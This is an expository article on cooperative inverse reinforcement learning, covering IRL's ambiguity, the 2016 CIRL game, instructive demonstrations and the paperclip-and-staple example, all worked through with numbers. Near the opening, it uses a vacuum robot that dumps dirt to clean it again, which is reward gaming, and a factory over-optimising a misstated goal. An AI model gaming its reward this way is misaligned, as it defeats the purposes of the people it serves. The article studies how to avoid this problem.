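# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the case of one unknown number and the limits of scalar reward

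## Rewards, and learning them from behaviour, before 2016

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who work towards the person's goals when only the person knows what those goals are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of how to get an autonomous machine to act on the values of the people around it. Both players receive the same reward, but the robot does not at first know part of the rule that determines it and has to learn that part from what the person does. In the best-known examples, the unknown part is a single number.

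The model applies a technique for inferring goals from behaviour to an older worry about machines, and it is hard to understand without some knowledge of both.

### The wrong purpose

The worry goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in once it has started, its users must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory worked as programmed, but maximum productivity was not what the owner wanted.

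Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat Wiener's warning and add a household example from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. A designer gives a vacuum robot a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best plan is then to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Suppose each cleaning earns one point, and a point loses a tenth of its value for every step the robot has to wait for it. A robot that cleans once and parks collects 1 point. A robot that cleans and dumps on alternate steps collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. If the designer instead gave a point for every step that ends with a clean floor, the robot that parks would collect 10 points and the one that dumps would still collect only about 5.3. That rule is better but not clearly safe, because it also rewards the robot for keeping people with muddy shoes out of the room.

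### States, policies and beliefs

The vacuum robot's problem has all the parts of a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of choice over time. A *state* describes everything that matters at one moment, for example that the robot is in the hall and the kitchen is dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving into the kitchen. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state; for example, the brush might pick up the dirt nine times in ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the kitchen got dirty.

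A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "clean if the room is dirty, otherwise move on". A *reward function* assigns a real number to what happens at each step. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ (γ was 0.9 in the arithmetic above). The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and an *optimal policy* is one for which no other policy has a higher value. Computing an optimal policy from known states, probabilities and a known reward function is usually called *planning*.

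Often the robot cannot see the whole state. From the hall, for example, it cannot tell whether there are crumbs under the kitchen table. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this situation. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, and revises it by *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of the new evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the robot gives crumbs a 30% chance, and a sensor at the kitchen door clicks 80% of the time when there are crumbs and 20% of the time when there are none. After a click the two weights are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the belief in crumbs rises to 0.24/0.38, about 63%. Russell, in *Uncertain Learning Agents*, suggested that partial observability is perhaps the main reason why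 intelligent agents need memory at all, and a belief is a compact form of that memory. In CIRL, the part of the state that the robot cannot see is something about the person's reward.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Planning derives behaviour from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. An observer watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make those actions optimal. Kalman studied a version of this problem in control theory in 1964, according to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Given a dynamical system and a control law, he sought the functions that the law optimises. In machine learning, the earliest work on IRL that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite is a three-page abstract by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Two years later, Ng and Russell published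 *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gives two algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic case of an observer who has seen only some stretches of behaviour.

They also identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Under that reward every policy collects nothing, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. For example, if a woman makes coffee every morning, her behaviour is consistent with her being indifferent to everything.

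The algebra gives the same answer. Ng and Russell proved a theorem that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate as follows. Let R list the reward of each state, let P hold the transition probabilities when the person follows her policy, and let Pₐ hold them when she takes action a instead. Her policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

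(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the reward she can expect to collect from each state onwards if she keeps to her policy. Multiplying it by P gives the reward she can expect after one step of the policy, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the reward she can expect after one step of a. So the inequality holds when she can't gain by switching to another action for a single step, wherever she starts. R = 0 satisfies it whatever she does, because both sides are then zero. The conditions are also linear in R, so the rewards that fit her behaviour fill a whole region, and the observer has no basis for choosing among them.

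Amin and Singh argue that some of this ambiguity matters less than the rest. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, does not change the person's behaviour in any possible environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, always lead to the same behaviour. The ambiguity is more troubling when two rewards differ in substance but the observed behaviour fits both. If there is no tea in the kitchen, a person's morning coffee is no evidence that she prefers coffee to tea, but the observer can add tea and watch again. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose any transition dynamics can recover the reward, up to scale and an added constant, from a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

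Even then, the zero reward cannot be ruled out, because it fits every experiment. Their definition of success does not require the observer to detect it. This exception is reasonable because a truly indifferent agent may behave in any way, including exactly like a coffee lover, so a method that always recognised indifference would get some coffee lovers wrong. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed and still cites the all-zero reward.

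### Features, noise and probability

Since behaviour alone does not settle the reward, the observer has to bring something to the problem. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, which a standard linear program can find. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind tasks such as driving, where a designer knows roughly what matters but would struggle to write down how one consideration trades off against another. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state:

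R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

In a household, φ₁ might measure how clean the floor is and φ₂ how much noise there is, while the weights θ record how much the person cares about each. The value of a policy is then the sum of each feature's expected discounted total multiplied by its weight. If the robot's totals equal the person's, it earns as much reward as she does, whatever her weights are, so nobody has to find them. But the robot has only matched her performance, not learned what she wants, so in a house where it can't achieve the same totals, it has no basis for choosing what to do.

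Real people also slip. They take the wrong turning, or make tea because the coffee tin was behind the flour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single best reward and computed a belief over all of them: start from a prior, treat each of the person's actions as evidence, and apply Bayes' rule. That requires the chance of each action under each candidate reward. The usual choice is the Boltzmann formula,

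P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if θ is the true parameter. The number β measures how reliably she chooses. Say coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0. With β = 0 she picks at random. With β = 1 she takes coffee 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%.

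A robot can also use the Boltzmann formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Suppose it starts with even odds between "coffee is worth 1 and tea 0" and the opposite. With β = 1, seeing a person choose one cup of coffee raises its belief in the first hypothesis to 73%, and a second cup raises it to 88%. The all-zero reward, which is hard to rule out when the observer assumes people choose perfectly, also becomes easier to reject. Under that reward, the formula makes coffee and tea equally likely every morning, so thirty coffees in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion. However, an observer that allows for error can mistake a careless person for one with weak preferences.

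Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same exponential form to whole paths rather than to single actions. Many probability distributions over paths can reproduce the observed feature totals. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those totals. It makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals. If there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their first road, the path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, even though the driver likes all three equally.

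They tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, including miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route over 78.8% of the distance. The action-by-action formula reached 77.3%, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4%. These gains in route prediction are statistically significant but modest. The study had no independent measure of what the drivers cared about, so it could not check the reward weights.

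Nor does maximum entropy remove the ambiguity altogether. It does allow an exact description of what is left, which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and attach any number ν you like to each state at each time step, with zeros at the end. Then π is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the reward

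r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ·E[ν(next state)] + ν(s),

where E stands for the expected value. Each choice of ν gives another reward that fits. Perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour in one environment therefore leaves one free number for every state and time step before the last.

### Wanting coffee, and only watching

One way to apply IRL to Wiener's problem is to have the robot watch people, work out their reward function and act on it. Besides the ambiguity of IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan, which they illustrated with examples about coffee.

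A robot that watches a person in the morning can correctly infer that she wants coffee. If it adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. An easy fix is to make the robot's objective from the start to maximise the person's reward, and to use its observations only to improve its estimate of that reward.

The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that the observer in IRL assumes the person is carrying out her task efficiently, as though she were alone. Watching her make coffee efficiently would not show a robot where she keeps the spare packets or what to do when someone has left the pot on the hotplate. If she wanted the robot's help tomorrow, she would slow down, explain the steps and open the right cupboard. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a practice pot under her guidance. A passive observer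 gets none of this help. Modelling the person as a Boltzmann chooser, who sometimes makes mistakes, does not solve the problem, because her mistakes are not meant to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count both the Bayesian and the maximum-entropy methods as variations on the same assumption of expert behaviour. They proposed making the robot a second player in the person's decision problem, which gives both of them a reason to cooperate in teaching and learning the task.

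### What "one-dimensional" can mean

Discussions of CIRL lean heavily on small cases, and "one-dimensional" is a natural word for them. It is also a treacherous one.

A *scalar reward* outputs one number, however many parameters it has. The taxi drivers' reward has 22 weights but gives each route a single cost. A *vector reward* outputs a list, such as 3 units of dirt removed and 20 minutes of noise, without specifying how much noise a clean floor is worth. *Scalarisation* settles that trade-off by combining the list into one number, for example with a weighted sum.

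It can also mean that the parameter θ is one number. Suppose the robot knows that the person's reward is the dirt removed minus θ times the minutes of noise, but does not know θ. This unknown affects nearly everything the robot might do, so if the person shuts the door on the vacuum cleaner, the robot also learns something about when to run the dishwasher.

In a still narrower case, the only unknown is how much one action is worth. The robot can wax the floor or leave it alone. Leaving it is worth 0 to her, and waxing is worth u, which may be negative. Once the robot learns u, it knows to wax if u is above 0 and to refrain otherwise, but it has learnt nothing about dishwashers. An argument about this case may fail when θ covers many actions at once. The reward is scalar in both the waxing case and the noise case, so neither can show whether one number adequately measures what a person values.

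Whether the robot knows the parameter matters just as much. If it knows that θ is 0.5, so that each minute of noise cancels half a unit of dirt removed, it faces an ordinary planning problem and can work out its best policy before anyone gets up. Watching the human may still help it keep out of her way, but won't teach it anything about her goals. If the robot is unsure whether θ is 0.1 or 2, the same kitchen becomes a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state and a slammed door is evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute all misalignment in AI to this gap in information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That sets aside the possibility that a machine fails to pursue the reward its designers gave it.

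## The cooperative game of 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to close the gap between what the person knows and what the robot knows by putting both into a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. This is an MDP in which two agents act at every step and receive the same reward.

### The parts of the game

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. A household with a vacuum cleaner provides an example of each element.

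- S is the set of world states, such as how dirty each room is and where the robot stands.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ. She can fetch the vacuum cleaner from the cupboard, while the robot can vacuum or sweep.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. The true θ stays fixed throughout the game, and only the human observes it.
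- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function, which turns the state, the two actions and the parameter into one real number.
- P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together. Both players know it, so it supplies the robot's prior.
- γ is the discount factor.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and T determines the next state. The robot does not observe the reward, and its policy picks an action using only the history of states and actions. If the robot could see the rewards, it could often work out θ from a few of them and would hardly need the human.

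*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses the same tuple, under the model's later name, the assistance game. It changes the order of play so that the human moves first in each step and the robot sees her action before choosing its own.

### A reason to teach and a reason to learn

In the household where each minute of noise cancels θ units of dirt removed, suppose the robot starts with θ equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. Vacuuming removes 10 units of dirt and makes noise for 10 minutes, so it is worth 9 to a person with θ = 0.1 and −10 to a person with θ = 2. Sweeping is silent and removes 4 units, so it is worth 4 to either person. Without more information, the robot should sweep, because vacuuming is worth −0.5 on average.

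If the human doesn't mind noise, each day of sweeping gives her 5 fewer points than a day of vacuuming. She could take the vacuum cleaner out of the cupboard and leave it in the hall. That takes 1 point of effort and cleans nothing, so she would never do it if she lived alone. But if the robot takes it as a sign that θ is 0.1, she gains 5 points on every later day. At γ = 0.9 those gains have a discounted total of 45 points, and they outweigh the effort for any γ above 1/6. If she can't stand noise, she leaves the vacuum cleaner in the cupboard, and the robot can infer from this that she minds noise.

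The robot collects the same points, so the information is worth just as much to it. Knowing θ in advance would raise its expected daily reward from 4 to 6.5. It therefore has reason to watch the hall, and perhaps to run the vacuum cleaner for a minute to see whether she shuts the door.

The tuple has no term for teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that both arise from the shared reward. Both therefore stop when they no longer increase it. In research on optimal teaching, by contrast, the teacher's objective is the learner's progress. The game also differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives because the employee has desires of his own. The CIRL robot has no desires of its own, so the human's remaining difficulty is communicating what she wants.

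A shared reward produces teaching only if the model also treats the human as someone who makes choices. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already described an assistant that sees a person's actions but not her goal, such as a dish she wants to cook or a folder she is looking for, and that tries to maximise the total reward from her point of view. Their model, a hidden-goal MDP, includes the person's policy π in its tuple, while CIRL does not. This policy is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". Fern and colleagues assume that she is unaware of the assistant's presence and beliefs.

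In effect, the human is part of the environment. She may leave the vacuum cleaner in the hall if π already has her do so, but nobody can use the model to work out whether doing so would benefit her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden goal as a special case of θ and the treatment of the human as the key difference between the two models.

A fixed policy does have the advantage that it can describe people as they behave, including their slips and habits, and that an assistant can learn it from data. Fern and colleagues started from a prior that favoured nearly optimal policies and updated it as the assistant watched. Their assistants substantially reduced the work of human subjects in two game-like computer environments, and compared favourably with a hand-coded system for predicting which folder a user was heading for. The CIRL experiments of 2016 used only simulated humans.

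### One planner for two players

The best play in a CIRL game is an *optimal policy pair*, one policy for each player, that together maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. Problems in which several agents share a reward but see different things are called *decentralised* POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that they are NEXP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. They are this hard because each player sees things the other does not, and so needs a belief about what the other has seen and now believes.

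In a CIRL game, both players see the state and both actions. The only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Because so little is private, the game can be turned into a POMDP with a single decision-maker (Theorem 1). Hadfield-Menell proves this in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by adapting a construction by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis.

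An imaginary coordinator sees only what both players see, so it does not know θ, which only the human sees. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a *decision rule*, which lists an action for every possible θ, for example "if your noise weight is 0.1, fetch the vacuum cleaner, and if it is 2, leave it alone". The human then takes the action that the rule lists for her θ.

This coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator can compute what the robot would do after any history. It can also compute what the human would do after that history for each θ, which gives a decision rule for the human. Conversely, the players can carry out any coordinator policy without an actual coordinator, because each can compute what the coordinator would choose and do their own part. The best coordinator policy therefore has exactly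 the same value as the best pair of policies.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which each state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| states. With 100 world states and 10 values of θ, there are 1,000. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations, which gets longer at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction in complexity as exponential. The count only helps if Θ is finite. If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, one has to round it to a grid or solve the game by algebra.

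The coordinator also has far more actions to choose from than either player. It picks one of |Aᴿ| robot actions and one of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| decision rules. With two actions each and two values of θ, it has 8 options. With ten values it has 2,048, and with fifty it has over two million billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later gave a way to avoid this growth. Even without the extra actions, helping someone whose goal is hidden can be hard. Fern and colleagues proved that their problem, in which the person's policy is fixed, is as hard in the worst case as POMDPs in general, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Their proof relies on rather contrived cases, where the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

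A corollary of Theorem 1 is that some optimal policy pair uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself in the human's case. This follows because the current belief is enough for optimal play in any POMDP. The coordinator can see the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ, and its belief about θ is the same as the robot's. If the robot is 90% sure that she tolerates noise, it makes no difference whether that belief came from a vacuum cleaner in the hall or from a week of open doors.

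She can track the robot's belief because she knows its prior and has seen everything it has seen. But she also has to know how it interprets her actions. A vacuum cleaner in the hall is evidence about θ only if she would have been less likely to put it there under some other θ. So the robot's change of belief depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done under a different θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence distinctive of these games.

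### Learning first, then working alone

Many robots learn in one period and work in another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an *apprenticeship* CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

Once deployed, the robot gets no more evidence about θ, so its belief stays as it was at the end of the lessons. Theorem 2 states that its best policy is then to act as though θ were equal to the mean of that belief. To see why, write the expected value of a robot policy π as an average over θ and over what happens when the robot follows π:

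E_θ[ E_π[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] ] = E_π[ Σ γᵗ E_θ[ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] ].

The two averages can be taken in either order because θ affects neither the transitions nor the robot's actions after the learning phase. The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the *mean reward function*, E_θ[R]. This holds for any reward. If R is linear in θ, with or without an added constant, then E_θ[R(s, a; θ)] = R(s, a; E[θ]), so the mean reward function is the reward function at the mean θ.

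Without linearity, the last step can fail. In the vacuuming example, the mean of 0.1 and 2 is 1.05. At that weight vacuuming is worth −0.5, which is the correct average, so the robot rightly sweeps. Suppose a programmer instead stores the logarithm of the noise weight as θ. The mean of the two logarithms corresponds to a weight of about 0.45, at which vacuuming seems to be worth 5.5. A robot that acts on its mean θ will therefore vacuum, even though the household and the evidence are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state Theorem 2 without requiring linearity, but the rewards in their examples are linear.

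When θ is one number and the reward is linear in it, a deployed robot needs only the mean of its belief about θ. A robot that considers 0.1 and 2 equally likely will therefore act the same as one that is certain θ is 1.05. The two might behave differently during the learning phase, because the first robot still has something to learn about θ.

In this game, ordinary IRL is one half of a policy pair. The human gives an *expert demonstration* if she maximises her immediate reward on her turn and ignores what the robot learns from it. The robot's best response is to use IRL to form a belief about θ and then plan as if θ were the mean of that belief. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game about paperclips and staples to prove that her best response to such a robot is not always an expert demonstration.

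### Demonstrations that teach

For larger problems, they needed a way to compute a good lesson without searching through every possible one. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of features, as Abbeel and Ng had, and assumed that the robot learns by matching feature totals. The human then chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, so the first term is the reward she collects during the lesson. φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose parameter is θ. The second term penalises a path whose totals differ from those, and η sets the weight of the penalty. At η = 0 the rule gives an expert demonstration.

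Suppose a map has a northern spot worth 1 point per step and an eastern spot worth 0.8. An expert who goes north and stays there for ten steps has totals of (10, 0) and a reward of 10. A robot that allows for error might expect totals of (5, 4) from a person with these rewards. A path that visits both spots and loses two steps on the way has totals of (5, 3), which are much closer to what the robot expects, but a reward of only 7.4. The rule selects this path once η exceeds 0.065. The squared distance is a proxy for how much reward the robot will later lose through its mistakes, which is what the teacher really cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the proxy because the real quantity took a lot of computation.

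"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the rule on a simulated grid. During the first half of the game, a simulated human steered from the middle of the map while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. The reward was linear in either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point on the map and weaker further away. The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. For each number of features, the experiment used 500 sets of weights sampled between −1 and 1, and the human taught each set twice, once with an expert demonstration and once with an instructive one.

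The main measure was *regret*, the reward that the robot lost by planning with its inferred weights instead of the true ones. A second measure, the KL divergence, compared the paths that the inferred and true rewards make likely, and a third was the distance between the two sets of reward values. Lower is better on all three. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis:

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
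|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were highly significant. On one sample map, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive path visited both good areas, and the robot's estimate of the map was much more accurate.

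The advantage of teaching was larger with 3 features than with 10 on the second and third measures, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret as a sign that three weights are easier to teach. On regret, the advantage was slightly smaller with 3 features (11.1 points) than with 10 (11.8). With 10 features, the inferred rewards hardly got closer to the true ones, yet regret fell by almost three-quarters. Apparently a robot can be wrong about much of what a person values and still do well on the map where it will work, though this is encouraging only if that map stays the same.

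"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also reports results for different values of β in the Boltzmann formula, which sets how reliable the robot expects the human to be. When the human gave instructive demonstrations, regret was lowest at an intermediate value. If the robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from what she does. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts that she will go straight to the best spot whether the second-best is worth 0.2 or 0.9, so she can't show it which value is right. If it expects a few mistakes, it also expects her to spend more time at the second-best spot the more that spot is worth, so she can teach it the value by how long she stays there.

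The simulated human in these experiments knew which algorithm the robot was running, and η had been set by cross-validation before the game began. So the results show that teaching would be worthwhile for someone who understood the robot that well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also predict that experienced users of such systems will teach in this way, but an experiment without people could not test this.

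### Agreeing in advance

Theorem 1 has a similar limit. An optimal policy pair is the best that the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but a designer can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption of perfect coordination "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the solution might help to train people to teach better.

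The human and the robot can each follow a sensible code and still misunderstand each other if their codes differ. For example, the robot reads the vacuum cleaner in the hall as permission to make noise. If the human meant "get rid of this thing", the robot will vacuum every day, which scores −10 points, instead of sweeping, which scores 4.

Two players can respond perfectly to each other and still settle on a poor arrangement. Hadfield-Menell proved this with a grid world that contains lava. Two kinds of human are equally likely, and they agree about everything except lava, which one likes exactly as much as the other dislikes it. During the lessons, the human cannot show her preference about lava directly, but she can choose among several equally good routes. Afterwards, the robot has to choose between a map with lava and one without. If she picks her route at random, the robot learns nothing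 about lava and has to guess. As long as the robot ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to choose more carefully, so neither can improve the outcome alone. If they agreed that one route means "I like lava" and another means "I don't", the robot would choose correctly every time. The opposite code would work equally well, but if the human used one code and the robot the other, the robot would choose the wrong map every time.

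Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games in which the players can work out a good code separately. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is building alone reasons that this was the only good move for the first shape and one of two good moves for the second. It raises the probability of the first shape only to a third, so it completes the second shape, and she could not have prevented this with any other move.

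A robot that expects her to have anticipated this reasoning does better. If she wanted the second shape, she would put a block on top, since that is no worse for her and avoids confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first. Both players can work out this code without discussing it, by starting from how a person would build alone. The guarantee covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside, and it assumes a human who reasons this way and rarely makes mistakes. If someone wants the second shape but puts her block at the side without considering the robot, the robot will build the first.

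## One unknown number: paperclips and staples

To prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best lesson, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed only one counterexample, and they chose a game small enough to solve by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies. The unknown θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she cares about paperclips compared with staples. To her, p paperclips and q staples are together worth

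θp + (1 − θ)q.

A person with θ = 0.8, for example, values one paperclip as much as four staples.

She moves first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, which ends the game. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1, and rewards in both rounds count in full. This is an apprenticeship game with one step of learning and one of deployment.

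### The robot's reply

The robot acts last and gets no further evidence, so by Theorem 2 it should act as if θ were equal to m, the mean of its belief. Then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50m + 50(1 − m) = 50. The mixed batch is at least as good as the staples when m ≥ 4/9, and at least as good as the paperclips when m ≤ 5/9. So the robot should make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

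The value of m depends on how she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first imagine a person who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot knows this rule and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3. The mean is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples.

An expert demonstrator follows a different rule because she considers only the two items she makes herself. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth 1 to her, and by convention she makes one of each. A robot that expects an expert therefore infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Likewise, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

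### Giving up two cents

Suppose the person knows that the robot will reply like this. Her choice of two items now decides the whole output of the game, which will be 92 staples, 51 of each or 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ to her. She is indifferent between the first two when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those two values she does best by making one of each, whereas an expert makes one of each only at 0.5.

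In the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) works through the case θ = 0.49, with values in dollars. Two staples are worth $1.02 to her and one of each is worth $1.00, so an expert would make the staples. The robot would then make 90 more, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00. She gives up 2 cents in her own round and gains $4.10 in the robot's. She would still come out ahead if she discounted the robot's round by 99%.

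This one case is enough to prove Theorem 3, which doesn't cover every game. A small change to the numbers would remove the effect. The robot makes 100 items when it mixes and 90 when it specialises. If the mixed batch were 45 of each, nobody would gain by asking for it, and the expert's choice would be the best lesson for every θ. The proof also relies on the convention at θ = 0.5. Without it, a robot that expects an expert would have no definite way to interpret one paperclip and one staple.

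Once she changes her rule, the robot has to reconsider its own. Two staples now mean that θ lies between 0 and 41/92, so the mean falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and 90 staples are still the best reply. One of each now means that θ lies in a range instead of having a single value, but the mean is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best reply. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so the two rules form a *Nash equilibrium*. Hadfield-Menell calls such an equilibrium in these games a *pedagogic equilibrium*, because the human teaches the robot.

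The robot replies the same way whether it expects an expert or a teacher, so programming it for the wrong one would do no harm in this game. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking game, by contrast, the robot built the wrong shape when it assumed that the human was working as if alone.

### Harriet and Robbie

Russell (2019) uses the game as his first example of an assistance game in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. He calls the human Harriet and the robot Robbie, and expresses θ as a price. A paperclip and a staple are always worth $1.00 together. If Harriet values a paperclip at 45¢ and a staple at 55¢, she would make two staples by herself, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, which is worth 10¢ less. Robbie then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50, so she gains 50¢ from his choice.

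Russell is most interested in how Robbie can know what Harriet's choice means. What he learns from it depends on how she chooses, which depends on what she thinks he will learn. Russell resolves this circularity by finding an equilibrium through *iterated best response*. The method starts with any strategy for Harriet, then alternates between finding Robbie's best reply and hers until neither changes. If she starts as an expert, her first reply moves the cut-offs to 44.6¢ and 55.4¢. Robbie's next reply is the same as his last one, so the process stops. The result is a simple code, or "a language, if you like", that neither of them had to learn from a programmer. Russell adds that a robot running ordinary IRL would not understand such a code. That is true of IRL in general, though in this game the robot would make the right batch anyway.

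Russell makes two claims about the solution that are slightly too strong. One is that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly. Suppose she values paperclips at 44.5¢. If Robbie knew this, he would make 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her, because 90 staples are worth only $49.95. But asking for the mixed batch would cost Harriet 11¢ in her own round and gain her only 5¢ in his, so she makes two staples and he makes 90 more. Robbie's choice differs from the fully informed one whenever her price for paperclips is between 4/9 and 41/92 of a dollar, or in the matching range above 50¢. Together those ranges cover about 1/400 of the possible prices, and within them Robbie's output is worth at most 11¢ less to her than it could have been.

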